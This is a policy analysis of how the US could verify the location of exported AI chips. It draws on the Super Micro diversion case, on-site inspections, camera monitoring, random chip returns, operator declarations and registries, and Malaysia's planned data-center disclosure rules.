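The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the company, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a press release from the US Attorney's Office in Manhattan, alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming to be their end user. A shipping firm allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China,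 including at least $510 million worth over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

Super Micro's compliance team wanted to see the servers, so the defendants allegedly filled the buyer's storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas. The company audited one rented warehouse in August 2025. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) adds that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made the buyer appear to have enough data-center space for its purchases. According to a report carried by the TV station KEYT, one auditor was away enjoying entertainment the buyer had paid for, and Sun supplied photos and videos of the staged servers.

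In December 2025, the Commerce Department carried out a post-shipment verification. Before the visit, prosecutors say, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, then put them on the replicas and their boxes. The warehouse's surveillance cameras recorded the brokers doing this. Avellar and Grunewald, citing the indictment, write that one of the defendants posed during the inspection as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

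The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang was still a fugitive that month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that the court has moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027. Super Micro is not a defendant and says the men deceived it.

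If the allegations are true, an inspector would have counted the right number of boxes and read the right serial numbers, because the fake servers carried genuine stickers. Checking the stickers on a larger sample would not have exposed the fakes.

Switching on a single replica would have exposed it as a fake. This is harder in a warehouse than in a data center, because an ordinary wall socket can't supply the 10 kilowatts or so that such a server draws. But the inspector could have opened a few cases and looked for the processors, or taken several servers at random to a place with enough power. Labels that tear when peeled would have been harder to remove intact with a hair dryer. Checking visitors' credentials against a list sent in advance might have caught the impersonator.

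Checking the leases could also have exposed the scheme, without anyone inspecting a server. If a server cost $400,000, $2.5 billion would buy 6,250 of them. At 10 kilowatts each, they would need more than 60 megawatts before cooling, about as much as a large data center. An auditor could have asked the landlord and the power company whether the buyer had close to that much power. Even without a false lease, thousands of expensive servers sitting in boxes should have raised questions, because AI chips lose value quickly and a real cloud company would want to install them.

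A surprise visit would probably have been less decisive, because the replicas from August were still available in December and the brokers needed time only for the labels and packaging.

The charges don't make clear whether the replicas fooled the Commerce Department's officer. Prosecutors describe the staging as an attempt to pass the inspection, and they announced the charges about three months later. The case is therefore good evidence that smugglers will prepare elaborately for an inspection, but weaker evidence that inspections fail.

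### When the chips are there

A visit can also find nothing wrong and leave the main suspicion unresolved. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, bought large numbers of Nvidia chips for data centers in Southeast Asia. After press reports that US officials suspected it of diverting some of them, Nvidia said in October 2025 that its staff had visited several Megaspeed sites and seen a commercial cloud business allowed under the export rules. More than a year later, the Justice Department was still investigating allegations of smuggling, according to Hindustan Times' *The Other Nvidia Romance With an Executive at a Company*. Megaspeed says it complies with the rules and has hired outside lawyers to look into the allegations.

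Working servers at several sites show that the company has a real business there, but a real data center might hold 90% of a buyer's chips while the rest are in China. To show that no chips are missing, inspectors would need to match the serial numbers at every site against those of all the chips the company had bought.

An inspector also can't see who is using a chip. Hindustan Times reports that Nvidia's partners set up data centers in places such as Malaysia that Chinese customers, including Alibaba, could use remotely. The hardware in such a data center is where it should be. According to Bureaucracy Times, BIS's November 2026 rule also requires a license in some cases where the exporter knows the chips will give companies headquartered in China or certain other countries significant remote computing access. To enforce this, an inspector would have to examine customer contracts and usage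 records as well as the hardware.

### Permission to enter

BIS officers have no police powers abroad, so they can normally enter a foreign data center only if its owner lets them in and the host government doesn't object. BIS's leverage comes from its control over future exports. It can refuse further licenses, and if it can't confirm that a company is a legitimate buyer, it can put the company on its Unverified List, which warns exporters and restricts sales to the company.

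China has used the need for its consent to control the visits. Under a 2004 understanding, the Chinese commerce ministry arranges US end-use checks and its officials accompany them. American officials complained for years about long delays. In October 2022, BIS announced that it would begin moving a company to the Unverified List if the host government prevented a check for 60 days. After another 60 days, BIS would begin moving the company to the Entity List, where most American goods require a license. The Chinese ministry allowed more checks soon afterwards. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) says Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly still limit what BIS can investigate in China.

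When a visit takes weeks to arrange and the ministry chooses the date, the holder has plenty of time to borrow chips or prepare replicas. This matters most for chips that BIS has allowed companies to sell in China, such as Nvidia's H20 before April 2025. An inspector can check for diverted chips without entering China, by visiting the warehouse in Malaysia or Thailand where the chips are supposed to be.

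The host country's own authorities can do much more than a visiting BIS officer. They can search premises without an invitation, seize documents and question employees. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwanese investigators searched some of Super Micro's offices and the homes of six people, though the company denies that anyone raided its premises and says it cooperated. Singapore is investigating possible false declarations about server purchases. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reports that Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry complained in November 2026 of limited cooperation from Super Micro, a claim the company disputes.

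However, these governments act for their own reasons. A false customs declaration is a crime in Singapore, but other countries may have no law against reselling an American chip to China, and a government that wants data centers built may be reluctant to search them.

### How many visits can BIS make?

BIS has few people for this work. In June 2025, Grunewald and Fist counted six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, including China, India, Singapore, Taiwan and Hong Kong. BIS reportedly had two in-house Mandarin speakers as of May 2024. The officers are responsible for every kind of controlled good, from aircraft parts to laboratory equipment. In the early 2020s, BIS did on the order of a thousand end-use checks a year worldwide, only some of which would have been for AI chips.

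When Grunewald and Fist wrote, BIS had a budget of $191 million, and the White House had asked Congress for $313 million for fiscal year 2026. It has since requested $450 million for 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not fully close the gap between BIS's resources and its duties.

Suppose that BIS wanted to visit 1,000 AI data centers once a year, and that each visit took two officers one week, including travel and the report. The visits would take 2,000 officer-weeks a year, or about 45 officers working 45 weeks each on nothing else. Six officers on the same schedule could make about 135 visits a year.

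BIS can choose sites by risk, and most large American cloud companies probably don't need a yearly visit. But smugglers often buy through short-lived shell companies, and finding these in time takes more visits.

### Who pays the auditor?

Private auditors could fill much of this gap. Avellar and Grunewald take up an IAPS proposal for BIS to accredit independent firms to inspect data centers, though no such accreditation system exists yet. BIS would set the standard and examine the reports, and the auditors would supply most of the labor. They could hire people who speak the local language and know how to check a lease in Johor or a company record in Bangkok. The seller could also make access for auditors a condition of the sale, which would give them a contractual right to enter.

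If the data center chooses and pays its auditor, an auditor who reports missing chips risks losing the client, and one known for finding them may not be hired at all. Having the seller pay doesn't remove the conflict of interest. In the Super Micro case, the audits were the server maker's own, and it had about $2.5 billion in sales to the buyer. Prosecutors allege that one of the server maker's managers helped the buyer get around the audits.

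Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers found that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. In a two-year experiment, they randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.

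BIS could copy most of this. Exporters could pay a fee per chip into a common fund, and BIS could assign the auditors and send its own officers to repeat a small share of the inspections. Repeating 5% of 1,000 audits a year would take 50 visits, which even its present staff could manage. An auditor who certified a warehouse full of replicas would risk losing their accreditation and the income that came with it.

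Accredited private auditors could still be bribed. A smuggler moving $500 million worth of servers can offer much more than an auditor's yearly income, and more than a factory with a pollution problem could. Sending two auditors from different firms would make bribery harder but would nearly double the labor. Host governments might also object to private firms gathering information for a US agency on their territory, so the agency would still need their consent.

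### The price of a visit

Avellar and Grunewald describe on-site inspections as labor-intensive and costly but do not give a price. As a rough estimate, two inspectors traveling for a week would cost $20,000 in pay, flights, hotels and report writing. An inspection also burdens the data center, whose staff must escort the visitors and shut down the sampled servers.

A $20,000 inspection costs $2 per chip at a site with 10,000 chips, but more than $300 per chip at a site with 64. The landmark servers for latency checks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or $2.50 to $12.50 per chip if they covered a million chips, regardless of how many are at each site.

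A yearly inspection of a very large data center may therefore cost no more per chip than a latency check. But latency checks can be repeated far more often, because the landmark servers could time every connected chip several times a day for almost no extra money. Weekly inspections of the 10,000-chip site would cost over $1 million a year, or about $104 per chip, and no operator would tolerate them.

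Avellar and Grunewald recommend using latency checks continuously and reserving inspections for high-risk exports and suspicious readings. If 2% of 1,000 sites produced a suspicious reading each year, the verifier would need only 20 extra visits a year, costing about $400,000. An inspector could also settle questions that latency checks cannot, such as whether an unresponsive chip is in storage as its holder claims.

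This arrangement works less well for chips that have never been online, because they produce no readings that could raise suspicion. The verifier would have to use other evidence to decide where to inspect, such as a buyer having ordered thousands of servers but rented only a warehouse.

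## Can chips be inspected without sending inspectors?

On-site inspections are expensive, and BIS has few officers to carry them out. Avellar and Grunewald describe three substitutes. Fixed cameras could watch the chips continuously. An auditor could direct a live video tour in which the data center's own staff carry the camera. Or BIS could pick a few chips at random and require the holder to ship them to a US embassy for examination.

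### What signed video proves

Avellar and Grunewald want the footage to come from a camera that has a secret key in its hardware and records the time. If the camera signs its footage with this key, the verifier can check which camera made it and that nobody has altered it since. The key alone doesn't rule out prerecorded footage, although they say it does, because a recording signed last month still has a valid signature. To rule out old recordings, the verifier needs a timestamp it can trust or, better, a fresh random number that the camera must sign along with the next few seconds of video.

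A signature and a timestamp don't show where the camera is. The holder can ship the camera to Shanghai with the chips, and it will keep signing genuine footage with the correct time. Avellar and Grunewald also ask for position data in the video, but a camera would normally get this from a satellite receiver, whose signal the holder can spoof, or from coordinates typed in at installation. They suggest a commercial model, the Axis Q6078-E, because the IAEA's purpose-built cameras are not for sale. According to Axis's documentation, the camera has digital certificates and secure key storage, but Avellar and Grunewald found nothing on whether it embeds the time or position.

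An inspector who bolts the camera to a wall knows where it is, and a seal can show whether anyone has moved it since, but this still takes one visit. Alternatively, a landmark server could estimate the camera's location by timing its signed replies, as it would for a chip. This could help with chips that are switched off in a warehouse, because the camera stays online when the chips can't reply.

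### Staged scenes and synthetic video

A signature protects the footage only against changes made after light reaches the camera's sensor. The holder still controls what is in front of the lens, which could be a screen or a room full of replica servers. More simply, staff in Shanghai could show the auditor the real chips, with the right serial numbers, and say that the building is in Malaysia.

In a live video walkthrough, staff show the outside of the building, the server rooms, the rack labels and the serial numbers. The auditor decides where they go next and may ask them to open a particular server or hold up a code, so a prerecorded tour would not work. The outside of the building matters more than the serial numbers for proving location, because an unbroken shot from a recognizable street to the rack links the chips to the building. If the video cuts out along the way, the auditor can't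 be sure that the footage before and after the break shows the same place.

Avellar and Grunewald consider live synthetic video a significant threat. Software that generates the picture during the call could in principle respond to unscripted requests too. Each request makes a visible mistake more likely, such as a serial number that changes when the camera returns to it, but such mistakes will probably get harder for auditors to spot as the software improves. A sealed camera that signs its own footage would help, because the holder would have to film a screen instead of feeding a false picture directly into the call.

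Avellar and Grunewald propose placing each fixed camera in view of at least one other, so that if someone hangs a screen in front of one, another records it. The holder could still cut the power to all the cameras, and the verifier might not be able to tell this from an ordinary power failure.

They also suggest adding laser scanners, as in a nuclear verification system called Laser Curtain for Containment and Tracking. The scanners detect movement across a virtual fence around the equipment. They also measure distance, so they would detect that a screen showing a server hall is flat. The holder would have to fool two kinds of sensor at once. A solid replica of the right size could still fool both, so someone has to test the servers before the monitoring starts.

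### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long used this kind of monitoring for nuclear material. *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016) calls its purpose "continuity of knowledge", meaning that cameras record between visits so that inspectors can rely on what they already know about the material. The IAEA had more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals in place at the time. Its newer cameras have long-lasting batteries, three layers of cryptographic protection and housings that reveal tampering.

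The IAEA's cameras supplement inspections rather than replace them. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the agency's basic method is to account for nuclear material through independent measurements. The American Nuclear Society lists 1,563 cameras alongside 3,011 field verifications, which took 13,612 days. According to an early IAEA article, film can show a shipping cask moving but not how much fuel is inside. Similarly, a video of a technician wheeling out a server doesn't show whether it contains eight chips or none.

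AI chips are also harder to watch than nuclear fuel. Spent fuel is radioactive and moves in heavy casks, whereas an AI chip fits in a backpack, and technicians regularly open servers for repairs. Scher and Thiergart want the cameras to focus on the chips, but chips in use sit under heat sinks inside closed cases. Cameras in a data center would also miss chips that smugglers divert on the way there. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests using video surveillance to detect tampering in storage and in transit as well.

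Nuclear monitoring also has a legal basis that AI chips lack. ESARDA (2021), a European association of safeguards researchers, points to the Euratom Treaty of 1957, which requires the European Commission to satisfy itself that nuclear material is not diverted from its declared use. A data center in Malaysia is under no comparable duty, so BIS would have to make cameras a condition of the export license. Even a government that has agreed to monitoring may withdraw consent. IranWire reported that inspections in Iran had ceased after five years under a special protocol and that the cameras would run for only three more months.

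### Asking for the chip itself

The idea of having holders send in chips comes from CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a paper from the Center for a New American Security. Grunewald co-wrote both this and the 2026 paper, so the later version is not an independent endorsement. Taken together, the two papers describe a process with four steps:

1. BIS draws random serial numbers from a registry of chips and their owners, which it would first have to create. CNAS suggests a draw every two weeks.
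2. The owner has perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship the chips by FedEx, DHL or UPS to a nearby US embassy, consulate or Commercial Service office.
3. Staff there compare each chip's identifiers with the records, look for tampering and check the carrier's receipt to see where the parcel came from.
4. BIS returns the chip within a day or two. If the chip arrives late, shows signs of tampering or never comes, BIS investigates or inspects the site.

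An owner may claim that a selected chip broke and was scrapped. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes verifying the disposal of such chips so that owners can't quietly resell them.

The examiner can test the chip away from the holder's premises, so a replica with a genuine sticker should fail. A genuine chip carrying another chip's label is harder to catch, because the examiner has to power it up and read its internal identity. CNAS budgets $10,000 per set for a high-resolution camera and a "simple plug-in scanner". This equipment may be enough for a card that fits an ordinary computer, but an H100 module from an eight-chip server needs a matching board and can draw 700 watts, so each office might need a test server.

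Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes recognizing a chip by the characteristics of its hardware rather than by an identifying key, which an opponent might extract. The method recognized chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

### How disruptive is a return?

CNAS estimated in 2023 that about 5% of AI chips fail each year, so returning chips for inspection would add little to the replacements that data centers already make. CNAS had to extrapolate this rate from older hardware and manufacturers' specifications. Avellar and Grunewald use a much lower figure, 0.45%, based on a study of chips in operation.

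*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,056 chips in Delta, a computing system at the University of Illinois. Operators replaced four of its 448 A100s in 895 days and two of its 608 H100s in 146 days. This is six replacements in about 1,340 chip-years, or 0.45% a year. With so few replacements, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 1%.

At a replacement rate of 0.45%, a data center with 2,000 chips replaces about nine a year. CNAS proposes sampling one chip in 2,000 each year, so returning that chip would add one replacement, an increase of about 11%. That is still a small burden, but under the earlier 5% estimate the increase would have been only 1%.

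Removing a working chip can also be awkward. NCSA's *DeltaAI Hardware and Network* explains that each of Delta's H100s is part of a "superchip" with a 72-core CPU, so returning the H100 would mean returning the CPU too. Nvidia's newer GB200 design puts two AI chips and a CPU on one board. In an ordinary eight-chip H100 server, a technician can remove one module but has to shut down all eight chips, take off a heat sink and avoid damaging a delicate connector. Server makers often reserve such work for authorized technicians, so a holder who rushed to meet the deadline might put the warranty at risk. BIS would need to settle this with the manufacturers first.

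If the whole server stood idle for four days, the lost rental income at $2.50 per chip-hour would be 8 chips × 96 hours × $2.50 = $1,920. BIS could lend the holder a replacement from a reserve stock. CNAS budgets 100 chips for that stock. But a replacement that arrived before the request would warn the holder. Spare chips in storage are much easier to return.

### Could the chip fly in from China?

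The purpose of the short deadline is to show that the chip was already in the country when the request arrived. CNAS acknowledges that this depends on a premise, that sending a chip from China in time would be either easy to detect or impractical. For Singapore, this is doubtful. A flight from Shenzhen or Guangzhou takes about four hours, so a holder might manage the following:

| Time | What happens |
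|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | BIS sends the request |
| By 1 p.m. | A technician in Shenzhen removes the chip |
| 5 p.m. to 9 p.m. | A traveler flies to Singapore with the chip in hand luggage |
| By 11 p.m. | The traveler brings it to the declared address |
| Tuesday, 9 a.m. | FedEx collects it |
| Tuesday afternoon | The US embassy receives it |

The parcel is on its way 24 hours after the request and arrives after about 30 hours. The carrier's record would expose a parcel sent directly from Shenzhen, but it would not expose this trip, because FedEx did collect the chip in Singapore on Tuesday morning. The record doesn't show where the chip was when BIS asked for it.

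BIS could close most of this gap by setting a deadline for collecting the chip instead of delivering it. If BIS booked the driver itself, and the driver had to collect the chip from the data center within four hours of the request, there would be no time to bring the chip from Shenzhen. Delivery could then take days without weakening the test. But four hours may be too long in Hanoi, which is only about three hours by road from the Chinese border. Honest data centers might also struggle to remove a chip that quickly, so many of the data centers that missed the deadline would have done nothing wrong.

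Customs checks add some risk for the smuggler, because the chip has to cross the border again to return to China. But Grunewald and Fist report that smugglers already label shipments as tea or toys, and a single chip is easier to hide than a server. At CNAS's sampling rate, a holder with 10,000 chips would receive about five requests a year, and five trips at $1,000 each would cost far less than one chip. An honest holder doesn't have to clear customs if the US office is in the same country, but if the nearest one is across a border, the paperwork alone could take longer than the deadline allows.

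The greater obstacle for many smugglers is that they have already sold the chips. A distributor would have to find the buyer in China who has the chip with the requested serial number, then persuade them to shut down a server and lend it out. Random returns therefore work well as a test of distributors who have sold the chips, but less well for a company that runs data centers in both countries.

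*5G CATS* (2026) describes a case in which asking for chips to be sent back for inspection might have helped. In October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million worth of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork about the end users. Investigators pieced together this case and a similar one from shipping and payment records, months or years later. A request to return one of the missing chips could have raised the alarm within days.

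### Costs and untested ratings

CNAS estimates that a worldwide return program with 30 offices would cost $10.9 million a year for 500 inspections, or nearly $22,000 per chip. Sending two inspectors would cost about the same, and they could check dozens of chips in one visit. With 5,000 inspections a year, the cost falls to about $2,400 each, because most of the money pays for permanent staff. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. At CNAS's staff costs, three offices handling 1,000 chips a year might cost around $2 million, or $2,000 per chip, not counting any test servers.

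A video walkthrough would be much cheaper, and might cost about $1,000 if the auditor spent one day on it, including the report. Fixed cameras cost more to set up. A site with 10,000 chips might need 60 cameras to cover every rack with overlap. At $3,000 each, they would cost $180,000, or $18 per chip, before installation and review of the footage.

Avellar and Grunewald rate both forms of video as medium in effectiveness (they provide meaningful assurance, but a sophisticated opponent could evade them) and random returns as high (even well-resourced groups linked to a state would find them difficult to evade). Both ratings are again judgments, and the high one seems generous as long as a holder has a full day to fly a chip in.

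Nobody seems to have published a field trial of any of these methods on AI chips. In 2023, CNAS proposed a pilot of a chip registry and inspections, at an estimated cost of under $1 million, but Avellar and Grunewald still classified random returns as novel in 2026. BIS could test the deadline cheaply by giving a team a chip in Hong Kong and seeing whether they can get it to the embassy in Singapore on time, with a local collection record.

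## What is a data center operator's declaration worth?

An operator declaration is a signed statement from a data center's operator about which chips it holds and where they are. Inspectors need a list of serial numbers to draw a sample from, and BIS can't ask for a chip back unless it knows who owns it. The operator is usually the best-informed source for these records. A declaration can name the exact rack, and because it needs no new hardware, it can cover old chips and chips that are boxed up or switched off. But the operator can easily give a false address.

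### What operators and buyers sign

Before a sale, the exporter can require an end-user statement. In the statement, the buyer names the company that will use the chips, says where and why it will use them, and promises not to resell them if that would break export rules.

Once the chips arrive, the operator can sign an inventory that gives each chip's serial number, server, rack and building. A total alone is much weaker, because an operator could swap 500 H100s for 500 older chips without changing the total. Periodic reports keep the inventory up to date by recording which chips arrived, broke or left.

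An operator sends a notice of transfer to tell the verifier about a move before it happens. If a chip's reply time jumps on the day the operator said it would move from Osaka to Tokyo, the verifier has an innocent explanation. Without a notice, the verifier has a reason to ask the operator about the jump.

In many data centers, the operator provides only the building, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own servers. The operator may not know which chips those servers contain. The tenant would therefore have to declare the chips, while the operator declares the space and electricity the tenant uses. The verifier can then check the two companies' declarations against each other.

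### Following one chip through the papers

Avellar and Grunewald propose tracing a random sample of chips through their documents, as certifiers do for sustainably produced commodities. BIS, the exporter or an accredited auditor could do the tracing.

Suppose Nvidia sells an H100 to a server maker in Taiwan, which sells the finished server through a distributor and a reseller to a data center in Johor, Malaysia.

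| Step | Main records | False entry that could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia to server maker | Sales record, chip's serial number | The record still names the original server after a repair shop has moved the chip to another |
| Server maker to distributor | Purchase order, invoice, end-user statement | The named end user is a front for someone else |
| Distributor to reseller | Invoice, air waybill | The quantity is right, but the reseller has a second buyer whom nobody names |
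| Reseller to data center | Delivery receipt, warehouse log | Someone signs for boxes that hold replicas, or that leave again the next day |
| Data center in operation | Inventory list, periodic report | The chip stays on the list after it has gone |

The paperwork is probably easiest to check at the top of the supply chain. Avellar and Grunewald name only a few major distributors, such as TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, but the resellers are numerous small firms worldwide. US export filings don't solve this because they cover goods leaving the United States, so a server shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia normally isn't covered.

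A chip's papers can therefore be complete and accurate except for the last entry. The reseller did buy the server, and the carrier did deliver it to Johor, but the declaration that it is still there is a lie.

To catch this, the checker should get records directly from companies that gain nothing from the diversion. A tracking record from the carrier is better evidence than the buyer's copy of it, and an airline's record of the same boxes leaving Malaysia a day later would be better still. Avellar and Grunewald think language models could do much of the reading, but they rate document checks as low in effectiveness and expect them to work only against opponents of low to moderate sophistication. They think the checks are most practical for confirming that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries don't sell directly to prohibited customers.

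### Why an unproven claim is still useful

A declaration gives the verifier a specific claim to test. If a chip is found in Thailand and no one has declared its location, the verifier may have no grounds for complaint, because Thailand is not a forbidden country. But if the operator had declared that the chip was in Johor, it has to explain the discrepancy.

Even a coarse method can prove some declarations false. Suppose a chip declared to be in Johor answers a landmark server in Hong Kong in 4 milliseconds. At fiber speed, a reply that fast means the chip is within 400 km of Hong Kong, but Johor is about 2,500 km away. A careful holder would delay the reply to avoid this, so the method may catch only careless ones.

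A signature also makes someone liable. Under US export law, a false statement to BIS is an offense in itself, even if it reaches BIS through another company. Prosecutors don't have to find the missing chips to bring this charge, but they must prove the statement was false.

Without an operator's declaration, it can be hard to hold anyone responsible after a resale. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what later buyers do unless they have "knowledge" of a planned diversion. Warning signs oblige a seller to ask questions, and the seller can't escape that duty by avoiding the answers. A detailed declaration makes it harder for the seller to claim ignorance, for instance if the declared data center turns out to be an apartment. Foreign resellers are liable too. BIS can fine them on its own authority, but a criminal case requires an arrest and usually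 extradition.

### What a registry can and cannot catch

A registry would collect the declarations of all operators and compare them with the chipmakers' sales records. Suppose that a holder in Johor has sent 500 chips to China and must still account for them. There are several ways to fill in the form:

- The holder can invent 500 serial numbers. The registry will reject them, because the chipmaker never made chips with those numbers.
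- The holder can copy the numbers of chips at another data center. When that data center declares the same chips, the registry will have one serial number at two sites. At least one declaration must be wrong, and the verifier can ask both sites to produce the chip.
- The holder can go on declaring the missing chips under their own numbers. The registry will find no contradiction, because the data center in Shanghai that now has them will not declare them.

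The last option is also the easiest. The fake servers in the Super Micro case allegedly carried genuine serial-number stickers, so a registry might not have flagged them either.

A registry is better at finding gaps between companies' reports. If the seller and the buyer must both report each sale, their reports won't match when the seller lists 800 chips and the buyer lists 720. A shell company that disappears will also stop reporting. But if reports are due every six months, a company could ship its chips to China the day after filing, and nobody would notice a missing report for almost half a year.

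Honest mistakes would cause false alarms. If operators reported a million chips twice a year and mistyped one serial number in a thousand, they would file 2,000 wrong numbers a year. Software that reads the numbers from the chips would avoid most typing errors, but an operator could alter the software's output.

### The Data Center Validated End User program

The United States recently had a program that combined declarations with site visits. Since 2007, BIS's general Validated End User program had allowed foreign companies approved in advance to receive certain goods without a separate license for each shipment. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended the program to data centers from October 2, 2024.

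Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that applicants might have to give BIS detailed information about their customers and security. The host government also had to assure the United States that the technology would be safe. Approved data centers had to keep inventory logs and report to BIS every six months. Like other validated end users, they also had to accept on-site reviews by US officials.

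BIS could severely penalize a large cloud company for lying by withdrawing an approval that the company needed for its next 50,000 chips. But a shell company would probably not have applied, or would have failed the review. The program therefore collected the best records from the companies least likely to smuggle.

In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for licensing AI chips worldwide, offered two types of approval. One, for companies from the United States and certain allies, covered data centers in many countries. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), these companies had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any single country outside that group. A company with 200,000 identical chips could therefore have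 put at most 14,000 in Malaysia. Companies also had to tell BIS 60 days before moving chips between countries under the approval. BIS could enforce these limits only if it knew where each company's chips were, and it relied largely on the companies' own records for that.

CustomsMobile shows that the conditions were still in the regulations on August 26, 2026, so Avellar and Grunewald were right to describe the logs and reports as current duties when they published that summer. Their description is now out of date. According to the National Law Review (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a BIS rule effective November 19, 2026 removed the data center program. BIS confirms that the rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. The data center program is older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so the rescission alone wouldn't show that the program ended, but both legal accounts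 name the program specifically. The general program from 2007 remains in effect.

Nobody seems to have published a study of how accurate the data centers' reports were.

### What the November 2026 rule records

The new rule does not appear to replace the inventory logs. Its closest equivalent is a monthly report on advanced chips sold to American-owned companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Suppliers can sell to these companies without a license if they file the report, while sales to other buyers in these countries generally require one.

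According to The National Law Review, the report names the parties and their ultimate parent companies, any additional end users and the ultimate destination. It also gives the product, export classification, computing performance, quantity and date. The listed items do not include serial numbers.

The only location in the report is the ultimate destination, which is where the chips are supposed to go. If 800 chips arrive in Johor in March and 300 leave for China in April, the March report is still an accurate account of the sale. BIS could learn more about other buyers by making inventory reports a condition of their licenses.

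The rule's other main records concern who uses the chips. They are meant to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of computing power abroad, meaning more than about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Exporters must obtain information about a foreign data center's checks on its customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control any of those customers. Suppliers selling without a license must also warn the recipient that renting this much computing power to Chinese companies would require one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

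A data center that refuses to answer may find it hard to buy chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS will presume the exporter knows of a violation if the data center refuses. BIS could apply the same presumption to location, so that a buyer who won't say where last year's chips are can't easily get more. WilmerHale doubts, however, that BIS clearly has legal authority for every part of the rule. A more immediate problem is that existing contracts may not entitle suppliers to the information they now need, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

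### Malaysia's plan and the electricity meter

Malaysia may soon collect some of the records that the American rule leaves out. On November 12, 2026, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centers would have to disclose how many AI chips they import and how much electricity they use. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that the government also wants to know who operates each site and where it is. Of 117 approved data center projects, 55 are operating.

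Johari said that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported chips and later re-exported them. An import count alone wouldn't show this, because it doesn't fall when chips leave. Malaysia has controlled exports of high-performance American AI chips since July 2025, but a smuggler won't report an illegal export.

The plan is not yet law. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that the government expects to put a data center bill before parliament in 2027. Johari has since said that operators will have to declare only chips subject to US export controls. The Vanguard USA notes that he did not say whether operators must give models and serial numbers, or whether anyone will inspect the sites.

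Electricity records could test a declared chip count because chips can't run without power. Suppose that an operator declares 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers. A server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load and, as a rough estimate, 2 kilowatts when it is on but idle. After subtracting cooling and other equipment, the declared servers should therefore draw between

1,250 × 2 kW = 2.5 MW and 1,250 × 10 kW = 12.5 MW.

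If a data center declared to hold 10,000 chips draws 1 megawatt, most of the chips must be switched off or missing. At 4 megawatts, all 10,000 could be in place, but the operator would be leaving very expensive hardware nearly idle. If that continued for months, the verifier should ask why.

Small diversions would be almost impossible to see this way. Removing 500 chips lowers the maximum power draw from 12.5 to about 11.9 megawatts, and ordinary changes in workload shift it by much more. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* warns that variation in chips' real power draw and a lack of physical audits could undermine the plan.

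A high electricity reading doesn't prove that the declared chips are there either. Electric heaters using as much electricity as 500 busy chips would consume about 5.5 million kilowatt-hours a year. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost roughly $550,000, or $1,100 per chip, which is little compared with the $30,000 a chip is worth. A holder could also run older chips that do useful work. Because Malaysia plans to exempt chips outside US controls from disclosure, the authorities might not know how much of the electricity those chips were using.

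The power test works best for exposing a data center that is mostly fake, such as a warehouse of replica servers. Johari also wants to bill operators for electricity capacity they reserve but don't use, which would make it more expensive to keep up the appearance of a large site.

### Forged papers and companies with nothing to lose

The main objection to declarations is that smugglers lie. They can forge a lease or an end-user statement and set up a shell company to sign it. A declaration from such a company may be worse than none if it leads the verifier to stop looking.

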